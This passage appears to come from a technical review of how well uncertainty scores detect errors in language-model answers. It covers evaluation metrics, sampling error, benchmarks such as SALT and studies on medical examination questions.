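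PRR usually ranks estimators in much the same order as AUROC. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.98 in Agnimo and colleagues' tests, and nearly perfect for pooled claims in Amit and colleagues' study. Standard PRR also covers the full range of rejection rates, including withholding 90% of answers, which few services would tolerate. For a developer who can withhold only 10%, the accuracy of the remaining answers is a more useful measure.

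PRR's main advantage is that it can use graded quality without a threshold, and this can change the conclusions. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 45 estimators by how well they detected contradictions of a source document, and again by how well they detected invented information. With yes-or-no labels, the two PRR rankings agreed, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.92 across three models. When the researchers instead used the share of the text affected, the correlations were negative, from −0.12 to −0.56. So estimators that were good at rejecting answers with many contradictions tended to be poor at rejecting answers with a lot of invented information. The reversal did not appear when the researchers correlated the estimators' scores with the share of affected text, so it depends on PRR as well as on the grading.

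Rank-calibration error, which also works with graded quality, measures how consistently average quality falls as uncertainty rises. Agnimo and colleagues divide the answers into ten equal groups by uncertainty and compare the groups' order by uncertainty with their order by average quality. The error is 0 if quality falls with each step up in uncertainty and 0.5 if it rises with each step. The measure requires neither probabilities nor a threshold for correctness, but it ignores the size of the differences between groups. An estimator whose groups range from 50% to 51% correct could get a perfect 0, just like one whose groups range from 5% to 95%.

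### Sampling error

An AUROC from a limited number of answers is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the size of the rarer class, because every pair needs one item from each class. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 1,000 independent claims has a standard error of about 0.015 if half the claims are wrong and 0.03 if a tenth are. Agnimo and colleagues' results show the same effect. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of sequence probability had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a task with 1,207 errors and 752 other answers, and 0.04 on a task with 1,928 errors and 72 other answers.

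These figures come from the bootstrap. The software draws a new set of the same size from the test answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC, repeating this 1,000 times. The spread of the results indicates the sampling error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile gives a 95% confidence interval.

For claims, the software has to draw whole answers, because claims in the same answer are not independent. If the model has mistaken an engineer for an architect, most of the claims in the biography will be wrong. For the easy and hard answers above, drawing the 20 claims one at a time would usually give an AUROC between 0.8 and 1, which makes the figure of 0.90 look fairly precise. But that figure rests on only two independent observations. If the software draws two whole answers instead, half of all draws will contain the same answer twice, and the AUROC is then 0.5.

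In a common approximation for averages, a correlation of $\rho$ between the $m$ claims in each answer increases the variance by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. In a realistic test with 25 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8, so 10,000 claims from 400 answers carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be 2.4 times as wide. Answers can also depend on one another. Agnimo and colleagues note that their intervals do not account for different prompts that draw on the same source document.

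A comparison between two estimators should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference in AUROC on each draw. Suppose two estimators score 0.74 and 0.71, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their separate intervals overlap widely, but if their scores have a correlation of 0.9 across draws, the standard error of the difference is only 0.013 and the gap of 0.03 is probably real. Testing them on different sets of answers would raise that standard error to 0.042, and the gap could then easily be due to chance.

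Testing many estimators also makes the winner look better than it is. If 46 equally good and unrelated estimators each had a standard error of 0.02, the highest score would on average be about 0.04 too high. Real estimators are often similar, which reduces the effect, but a developer should still retest the winner on new answers.

Paired comparisons can also test an estimator against answer length. An interval far above 0.5 is weak evidence for an estimator if the token count does equally well, so Agnimo and colleagues calculated paired intervals for the difference in AUROC between each estimator and the token count. This baseline is informative only if length varies. On their long encyclopaedia-style task, 99% of Llama 2 13B's answers reached the 256-token limit, and the length baseline's AUROC was 0.50. That result does not show that length would be uninformative in a service that lets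 answers finish.

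## What large comparisons on long outputs found

A high AUROC on one set of biographies may depend as much on the subject, the labels or the model as on the estimator. Studies that compare dozens of estimators or models can help separate these influences. They have found that scores that work on one kind of long output often fail on another, and that token probabilities are poor at identifying which part of an answer is wrong.

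### Long answers with only one correct form

Amit and colleagues avoided unreliable labels by using tasks for which software can compute the entire answer in advance. Their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), has six main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Elements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complementary strand, swapping A with T and C with G | 300 | 97 |
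| Kronecker product | Every product of an entry in one matrix and an entry in another | 300 | 29 |
| First-order logic | All variables whose truth value follows from some formulas | 400 | 21 |
| Word collection | Every word of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 300 | 20 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 13 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two small matrices | 300 | 3 |

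An element is the smallest part that means something by itself, such as one number in a matrix. A line is a larger group of elements, such as a row. The researchers ran 55 models, from Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They scored each element and line with simple functions of its token probabilities, with P(True), and with the model's stated confidence. Their averages weight every task equally, so matrix multiplication, whose answers are not very long, counts as much as DNA translation.

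Within single answers, the AUROC for elements was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, often little better than random guessing. Pooled AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for elements, and the difference was too consistent across models to be a coincidence.

Scores probably rank rows better than single numbers because adding up several weak signals averages out some of the noise. Suppose the five numbers in each row are either all right or all wrong, the random parts of their scores are independent, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. A score with an AUROC of 0.60 on single numbers would then reach about 0.71 on rows. The benefit is much smaller for a row with one wrong number and four right ones, and an answer with one wrong dose is closer to that case.

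Scores from token probabilities beat P(True) and stated confidence at both ranking and calibration. The sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in an element or line was the best score for ranking. Part of its lead may come from length, since a four-digit product has more tokens than a one-digit product and is also harder to calculate.

### How far matrices stand in for prose

These tasks favour token probabilities in one respect. Each problem has only one correct text, so a model has no legitimate choice of wording or of what to mention. In a paragraph about a drug it has both choices, and they lower token probabilities throughout. If token probabilities rank elements poorly even when those choices are absent, there is little reason to expect them to do better in prose.

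SALT's labels contain no judge's errors, but they are stricter than a reader's would be, because software compares the answer with the correct one position by position. If a passage mentions a cat, a dog, a horse and a cow, and the model lists "cat horse cow", both "horse" and "cow" count as wrong, although the only mistake was leaving out the dog. The model may well have given "cow" a high probability, and rightly so, but this is scored as a confident error. When Amit and colleagues let software line up the two lists before marking, the share of correct elements rose, particularly in the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake.

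The errors also differ from those in a medical answer. The DNA task states its rule in the prompt, so a model that answers wrongly has lost its place or copied badly rather than learned a false fact. SALT therefore provides little evidence about learned misconceptions. It also leaves out every method that compares several samples, so its poor results do not apply to the claim scorers that worked best on biographies.

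Amit and colleagues checked whether their results on SALT carry over to other tests. The ranking of models by accuracy on SALT had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The ranking of confidence scores on SALT agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro. It agreed better with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, at 0.68 for AUROC on lines.

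### Errors that lead to more errors

SALT's exact labels let researchers track errors through an answer. When 15% of the earlier elements were incorrect, the next one was correct only about half the time. This doesn't prove that earlier errors cause later ones, because a hard problem would produce both. To test this, Amit and colleagues took a model's partial answer on the DNA task, changed some correct elements to wrong ones or the reverse, and had the model write the next element again.

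Adding errors lowered the chance that the next element was correct by 23 percentage points on average, while repairing errors raised it by 12. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten elements. Even with no earlier mistakes, the estimated chance of a correct element fell from 92% at the start to 23% in the longest answers, with nearly all of the fall in the first 67 elements. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so the link between length and errors is only a correlation.

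In DNA translation, each letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake gives the model no logical reason to make another. In prose, an earlier mistake can give it such a reason, as in the biography of the supposed architect. The effect could therefore be larger in prose, although nobody can work out how large from DNA strings.

The calibration error of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end, which suggests that the models stayed confident as their accuracy fell. A confidence of 0.9 may therefore be less reliable in the last sentence of an answer than in the first.

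### Reasoning before the answer

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of similar models, one trained to reason at length before answering and one not. They found that reasoning training raised precision, here the share of elements that are correct, by about 78%, but lowered AUROC. The paper's figures for the fall in AUROC differ widely. The main text gives 23.3%, while an appendix gives medians of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models prompted to think step by step, and 11.6% for reasoning models with that prompt.

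These are relative changes. From an AUROC of 0.75, a 5% fall is a modest loss, to 0.71, but a 23.3% fall leaves 0.58, at which point the score is nearly useless. The medians are probably the better guide to what a typical model loses.

One likely cause is that the scores used only the tokens of the final answer. A reasoning model usually reaches a number before it starts writing the answer, then copies it with a probability close to 1, whether or not it is right. Any uncertainty would have appeared earlier, in the reasoning.

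Some detectors do use the reasoning. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning itself or only to the answer at the end. They drew ten chains of reasoning for each problem and altered them in two ways:

- In the first test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning alone.
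- In the second, they deleted the steps that announce the answer.

The labels did not change, so a chain that originally ended in a wrong answer still counted as wrong. A detector that responds to the reasoning should perform about as well as before.

The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The first number in each cell is for replaced answers and the second is for deleted ones.

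| Detector | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples with the same answer | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| RACE | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the samples | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| TRACT | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The first row had to be 0.50 in the first test because the score is the same for every problem when all the answers agree. Semantic entropy behaved the same way, so it also depended on the final answers. With the answers deleted, it stayed within 0.01 of chance on GPQA for all five models, as expected if every long chain of reasoning formed its own group. On MATH-500 it did much better with some models, up to 0.80 with Nemotron 30B. This may be because the last line of a calculation often contains the result even after the stated answer is deleted.

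RACE is the most worrying case because it is meant to check whether chains of reasoning are consistent with one another and with their answers. But on GPQA, its ranking was largely reversed when all the answers were correct.

TRACT, Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, uses no language model. It counts text features such as hedging words, question marks, changes in the length of steps, and how much vocabulary the samples share. It is stable partly because it discards the answer steps before counting anything. TRACT did not always perform best: with Nemotron on MATH-500, it scored 0.67 and 0.63, while plain cosine similarity scored 0.76 and 0.77. On a puzzle about swapped objects, it scored only 0.45 with Amazon's Nova Pro. Because it detects signs of hesitation, it would miss a fluent chain of reasoning built on a false premise.

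Passing both tests proves little by itself, since random scores would also be stable. Failing them matters more for a long answer than for a mathematics problem, because a student may care only about the final number, while a patient reads every sentence and there may be no final answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues used only problems with one accepted answer and note that open-ended text would need different alterations. For example, one could correct the dose in the dorvexatine answer and check that the confidence in the other seven claims stays the same.

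### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 estimators on the same models across four tasks: LongWiki (encyclopaedia-style answers), RAGTruth (summaries and other texts based on supplied documents), PreciseWikiQA (short factual questions) and NonExistentRefusal (questions about invented things, where accepting the premise is an error). Each test used about 2,000 questions per model.

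The three models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. The researchers chose them from RAGTruth, whose annotators had marked the unsupported passages in texts written by specific models. A newer model would have needed new texts and new annotation. RAGTruth does not include token probabilities, so the researchers ran each saved text through the model that had written it and recorded the probability of every token. Because this requires open weights, they kept the three small open models in the collection. They used the same models for the other tasks so that differences between tasks would not come from differences between models.

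The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. LUQ here is the whole-answer version, which averages how strongly the samples entail rather than contradict one another.

| Score | LongWiki | RAGTruth | Short questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
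| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| P(True) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

No score does well in every column. LUQ is the best of these on LongWiki and on short questions but the worst on RAGTruth, where its ranking is largely reversed. The researchers measured how well rankings transfer using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of estimators that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.09 to 0.13 when the dataset changed and the model stayed the same, so about 55% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. When the model changed and the dataset stayed the same, τ was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on short questions, but 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on invented things.

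A published ranking therefore barely helps in choosing an estimator for a different kind of task. On LongWiki or short questions, a ranking from one model is a fair guide to the ranking for another, at least among these three models, two of which are from the same family.

Some of the 46 estimators also overlap. Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and a method that combines sequence probability with the similarity between samples ranked answers in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.78. If all three give an answer high uncertainty, their agreement is therefore only weak confirmation that the answer is wrong.

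The results on LongWiki look poor, but the labels may explain part of that. The F1@32 rule penalises short answers even when every claim is true, and it marked 74% to 89% of answers as errors. Even AlignScore, which compared each answer with the relevant Wikipedia page, had an average AUROC of only 0.67, barely above LUQ, which used no reference. Either AlignScore is a weak checker of long texts or the labels measure something other than accuracy, and both are plausible. The estimators ranked similarly whether answers were labelled by precision alone or by recall alone, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 between the two rankings.

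Some of the worst scores came from methods with a training stage. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a model's hidden states are, was among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers need not look unusual, because the same model writes them in the same way as right ones. Mahalanobis distance does not use answers marked right or wrong, so this result is not evidence against classifiers that learn from them, which did well in Tan and colleagues' tests on short questions.

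### Length on RAGTruth

Answer length alone predicted errors well on RAGTruth, so some of the estimators may simply have been measuring it. Sequence probability combines length with perplexity, and comparing the three scores shows where its signal comes from:

| Model | Number of tokens | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
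| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

For both Llama models, perplexity ranked answers in the wrong order, and sequence probability scored above 0.5 only because it also depends on the number of tokens. Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity tends to fall with length, and longer answers in RAGTruth contain more errors, which is consistent with the wrong ranking. For Mistral, however, sequence probability did better than length alone.

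Comparisons among answers of similar length confirm this. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length groups for Mistral, but fell to about 0.5 or below for the Llama models. Another score, which sums a measure of the model's attention weights over the tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth and a correlation of 0.61 with length. For Llama 2 13B, its AUROC was 0.50 on the shortest answers, no better than chance, and 0.77 on the longest. Length cannot fully explain that score's performance, but the score would not help a developer whose system gives brief answers.

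### Moving from short answers to long ones

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 estimators with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini under conditions closer to real use. They found that methods designed for short answers can work on long ones after some adaptation, but less well than on short ones. Averages from Agnimo and colleagues, for the same models on both kinds of answer, indicate the size of the loss. From short questions to LongWiki, sequence probability fell from 0.71 to 0.56, semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.54 and LUQ from 0.74 to 0.65. The labels also differ between the two tasks, so length is not the only possible cause.

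A developer needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and a threshold chosen on one set of short answers can work badly even on another set of short answers. Bakman and colleagues used 500 marked answers to choose thresholds that would catch a target share of errors, then measured how far the share caught on new questions was from the target. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, when Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions.

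| Score | Threshold set on trivia | Threshold set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Average log probability | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Average disagreement between samples | 4.1 | 16.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 25.5 |

With P(True), a developer who wanted to catch 80% of errors could easily end up catching 55%. Training on marked answers did not prevent such misses. For GPT-4o mini, a small model trained to turn token probabilities into a confidence score missed its target by 29 points when its threshold was set on mathematics questions. Moving from short to long answers would often be a bigger change than moving from mathematics to trivia. For example, a threshold on sequence probability that suits 20-token answers would flag almost every 200-token answer.

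Typing errors and earlier turns of conversation made little difference to most methods, but a prompt that told the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made many of them worse. Scores based on token probabilities worsened most with GPT-4o mini, while scores based on comparing samples worsened less. The researchers designed the prompt as an attack, but a company could easily write a similar one to make its assistant sound decisive.

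Averaging several scores often improved the results. Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with the best partner score for each model and got AUROCs 5 to 20 points higher than with TRACT alone. Part of that gain may come from the partner score comparing final answers, which TRACT does not do. Combining scores probably helps most when they use different information, so averaging sequence probability with claim-conditioned probability would add little.

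### Why the studies seem to disagree

The results are consistent on two points. Asking a model about its own answer gave weak scores in nearly every test. P(True) averaged between 0.42 and 0.51 on the four tasks of Agnimo and colleagues, except for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, at 0.63, and it did worse than token probabilities on SALT. Semantic entropy over whole texts was also close to chance on both LongWiki and the science questions with their answers deleted, as expected if whole paragraphs rarely match in meaning.

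Other results on entailment and contradiction conflict because they compare different units of text. Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment beat non-contradiction for single claims. Agnimo and colleagues found the opposite on LongWiki, where average disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.65 when measured by contradiction and 0.57 when measured by missing entailment. On short questions, the order changed again, to 0.69 for contradiction and 0.75 for entailment. Short answers and single claims can entail each other or find support in a longer text, so a lack of entailment is a warning. Two paragraphs rarely entail each other even when both are true, so contradiction is the more useful sign for them.

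Unit size also explains why lines did better than elements on SALT while claims did better than sentences in biographies. SALT's scores add up token probabilities, and a longer unit has more of them to add. In biographies, an entailment model has to assign one label to each unit, which is harder when a sentence mixes several claims.

LUQ probably fell from 0.65 on LongWiki to 0.37 on RAGTruth mainly because of the labels and the task. RAGTruth counts true but unsupported statements as errors, so a model that adds the same well-known fact to all ten samples is marked wrong even though the samples agree completely. RAGTruth also mixes three kinds of writing. If one kind produces both more unsupported statements and more uniform texts than the others, a score based on disagreement will assign lower uncertainty to the answers with more errors.

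Summed log probability performed best on SALT, where each element has one correct form, but was mediocre on LongWiki, where the sum includes hundreds of choices of wording. LongWiki answers also tended to stop at the token limit, so length could not improve the estimate. Amit and colleagues measured ranking within an answer but did not test prose, while Agnimo and colleagues tested prose but gave each answer a single score. Neither study measured how often the least certain sentence in a paragraph written for a patient is the one with the wrong dose.

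## What tests in medicine and other specialised fields found

Medical researchers have tested uncertainty scores on professional questions several times since 2024, and the scores often did well. But most of these tests used answers that were only an option letter, a few words or a single diagnosis, so they don't show how well a score would detect a wrong dose in a paragraph-long answer.

### How specialised text differs

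Methods that compare answers by overall similarity are badly suited to specialised text, where a small difference in wording can change the meaning more than it usually does in everyday text. In a prescription, 4 mg and 40 mg differ by one character, and in a legal letter the wrong section number refers to a different rule.

Rare terms can distort token probabilities. The software splits an unfamiliar drug name into several tokens, and once the model has written the first, the rest are nearly certain. Suppose a model gives the first of five tokens a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.99. The geometric mean for the name is 0.78, which makes a doubtful choice of drug look fairly safe. A common one-token word with the same initial probability would score 0.3.

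Specialist facts also appear less often in training data, which could make errors easier or harder to detect. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, argue that models trained on little professional medicine invent answers confidently, which makes the entropy misleadingly low. Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays suggests the opposite, since a model with no pattern to follow should guess differently each time. Both can happen. A model's guesses at the dose of dorvexatine should vary if its training data included neither that dose nor a similar drug, but if the data included a common drug with a similar name and a dose of 40 mg, the model may answer 40 mg every time.

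Entailment models are another weak point because most were trained on everyday sentences. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa, a model often used to group answers for semantic entropy, to tell whether a text is faithful to a source. Its AUROC was 0.977 on general texts but 0.515 on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with research abstracts, where it marked nearly every claim as a hallucination.

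Vocabulary explains only part of that fall. ChatGPT had been asked to write the false texts in the general set, and on the question-answering part the detector did almost as well without the source, so it had probably learned to recognise the style of the fakes. In a fairer comparison, with both models trained on the same 484 biomedical examples, DeBERTa reached 0.582 and PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.808. The test set had only 106 claims, but the gap is large.

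Labels cost more in specialised fields because only specialists can mark the answers. This is one reason researchers often use examination questions, which come with an answer key.

### Scores near chance in 2024

In one of the early medical comparisons, Wu and colleagues gave the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat questions from three collections: PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe, based on a research abstract), MedQA (professional licensing examinations) and MedMCQA (medical entrance examinations). They sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. Each cell lists the AUROC for the smaller model first, then the larger one.

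| Score | PubMedQA | MedQA | MedMCQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between samples | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Two-phase verification | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.59 |

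In two-phase verification, Wu and colleagues' own method, the model explains its answer step by step and writes a question about each step. It then answers each question twice, once without seeing the step and once with it. The uncertainty is the share of steps for which the two replies differ in meaning. The method does examine the prose of the explanation, but the label used to evaluate it still records only whether the final answer was right. Its lead over the other methods is also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues give neither confidence intervals nor the number of questions.

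Weak models probably account for much of the poor result. The 7-billion-parameter model got 30% of MedQA questions right, when guessing among four options would get 25%. If it knew the answers to 7 questions in 100 and guessed the other 93, about 23 guesses would be right by luck, and nothing in the model's behaviour would distinguish them from the wrong ones. Even a score that identified every guess would then have an AUROC of only about 0.6.

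Real models also have partial knowledge, so low accuracy does not always make their uncertainty scores useless. In a later test that drew partly on the same collections, Llama 3.2 3B answered only 42% of questions correctly, yet semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.87. The researchers drew ten answers instead of five, which makes inconsistency easier to detect. A model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all five samples about 33% of the time, but in all ten only 11% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the options before each sample. A model that tends to pick option B regardless of its content looks certain if the order stays the same, but shuffling makes its answers vary. Wu and colleagues do not mention shuffling the options.

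### When the answer is a letter

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case for token probabilities, because the whole answer can be one token. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, asked nine models 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The models had to reply with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The probability of the letter had an AUROC of 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51 and 0.70 for the same two models. It was nearly always above 80% across the models, and GPT-3.5's was typically 100.

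GPT-4o made about 280 errors. The threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was a letter probability that rounds to 100%. Flagging every answer below it would send a physician about 710 answers, including some 240 of the errors. About 36 (2%) of the 1,810 answers that passed would still be wrong. That would be a useful filter for a system that answers in letters. Letter probability was less reliable for small models in other languages. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

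Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let models write an explanation as well as an answer. They used 1,810 four-option questions: 870 from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 from five less common fields, such as occupational therapy and biomedical engineering. They tested ten open models and compared semantic entropy with the average token probability, the probability of the whole answer and the model's stated confidence. Semantic entropy did best overall. The table gives semantic entropy's results for seven of the models at temperature 1. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.6 and produced a similar ranking of the models.

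| Model | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60% | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| s1.1 32B | 84% | 0.85 | 0.08 |

A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the quality of its uncertainty scores here. The model with the fewest correct answers has one of the highest AUROCs. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest AUROC but the worst calibration.

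These results do not show that semantic entropy works on long answers. The prompt asked for a concise answer that began with the letter of the chosen option. Testoni and Calixto marked the letter against the answer key and grouped the samples by letter. Grouping by letter avoids the problem that whole paragraphs rarely match, but it ignores the explanations, so ten answers with contradictory explanations would have had an entropy of zero if they all chose option C.

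An example in the paper's appendix shows what such marking can miss. DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the heart murmur of a man with a suspected tear in the aorta. Its reasoning concludes that the murmur should be diastolic, occurring while the heart fills. It then states that none of the options is diastolic, although option B is, and selects C. Because the test records only the letter, it misses the false statement, which a doctor reading the reasoning would see.

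The comparison also put token probabilities at a disadvantage. The researchers computed them over the whole written answer, where the letter is one token among many, but computed semantic entropy from the letter alone. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of just the letter and got good results on the same kind of examination question. Much of semantic entropy's lead may therefore come from using only the letter. A long answer with eight claims has no single token that could be used this way.

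Sampling ten answers is slow, so Testoni and Calixto also tried to predict errors from a single chain of reasoning. They counted its tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait", and fitted a simple regression on 40% of the dataset's questions. On the remaining 60%, the regression predicted errors nearly as well as semantic entropy for both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, although it helped little for s1.1 in the less common fields. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models. Using "Wait" more often was associated with more errors in DeepSeek-R1 but slightly fewer in s1.1, so a developer would have to refit the regression for each model.

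The study also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of a score. The method samples 20 answers to each of many questions with known answers, then finds the minimum share of samples an option needs for the correct one to be kept 90% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, this meant keeping any option that appeared in at least 35% of the samples. On new questions, the sets should contain the correct option at least 90% of the time, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. DeepSeek-R1 reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18 options per set, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 85.5% with an average of 1.08 and missed the target in all six common specialties. As used in the study, the method needs a list of options, which a patient's question about a drug doesn't have.

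### Differences between specialties

Testoni and Calixto conclude that an average over all of medicine hides large differences between specialties. They also tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models and judged them accurate and well calibrated but surprisingly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4.1, with the number of errors calculated from the accuracy and the number of questions.

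| Field | Correct answers | Errors, roughly | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 89% | 15 | 0.90 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 14 | 0.75 |
| Neurology | 88% | 18 | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 25 | 0.71 |
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 6 or 7 | 0.95 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 89 | 0.50 |

Some of this variation is probably chance. With about 15 errors, an AUROC has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.08, so the gap between cardiology and gastroenterology could easily be chance. The excellent result in clinical psychology depends on six or seven wrong answers. The open models made more errors, so the differences between specialties are better supported for those models.

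The speech-language pathology results need a different explanation. All 13 models answered between 27% and 35% of questions correctly there, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although GPT-4.1 got 88% or more in every other field. A faulty answer key would produce this pattern, and if its labels were close to random, any uncertainty score would have an AUROC near 0.5. Testoni and Calixto also report an average of calibration error and Brier score of 0.016 for GPT-4.1 in this field, which seems too low. If 31% of answers are right and the uncertainty score does not separate them from the wrong ones, the Brier score should be about 0.21 at best, so the average should be above 0.1. The claim that the OpenAI models are well calibrated therefore needs checking.

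The low AUROCs in the other fields are easier to believe. A strong model answers most questions correctly, and Tan and colleagues' work suggests that the remaining errors may be mostly self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

Results also varied with the type of question. Most of the ten open models did best on definitions, where accuracy ranged from 65% to 87%. Seven of the ten did worst on questions about procedures and operations, where accuracy ranged from 44% to 72%. Uncertainty scores were worse at separating right from wrong answers on the harder types. A hospital that tested a system only on definitions could therefore overestimate both its accuracy and the value of its warnings for surgeons.

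### Short answers in free text

In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues asked questions without answer options and had physicians mark the answers. The questions came from licensing examinations (418), case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (200) and a set written by two of the researchers (105). Two physicians marked each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

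The researchers measured agreement among 15 samples in two ways. They had GPT-4 count how many matched the most common answer, and they compared the answers' embeddings. The table gives the AUROC of the better method for each model.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement between samples was usually a better uncertainty estimator than token probabilities or stated confidence. For three of the four models, it worked better on diagnosis than on treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more text about diagnosis, or that several treatments are often partly right while only one counts as best. In the second case, a model could vary between reasonable treatments or consistently choose the second-best one, and either would weaken the link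 between variation and error. Long answers have this problem more often because they can be right in many different ways.

Embeddings ranked answers best but were poorly calibrated. Nearly all the similarities were between 0.8 and 1, so a doctor who read 0.85 as "85% certain" would be misled. GPT-4's count ranked answers slightly less well, but its values were closer to the actual share of correct answers.

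The models reasoned before they answered, but the physicians graded only the final diagnosis or treatment. For the journal cases, the prompt limited the diagnosis to fewer than ten words. If the researchers could not get one clear answer from a model, they left the question out.

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, tested semantic entropy on questions from a British examination for obstetricians and gynaecologists. The questions come from a private collection, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers rewrote the questions to require short answers and sampled ten answers to each. The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, covers 1,670 questions and reports an AUROC of 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.62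 for perplexity. GPT-4o answered about half the questions correctly.

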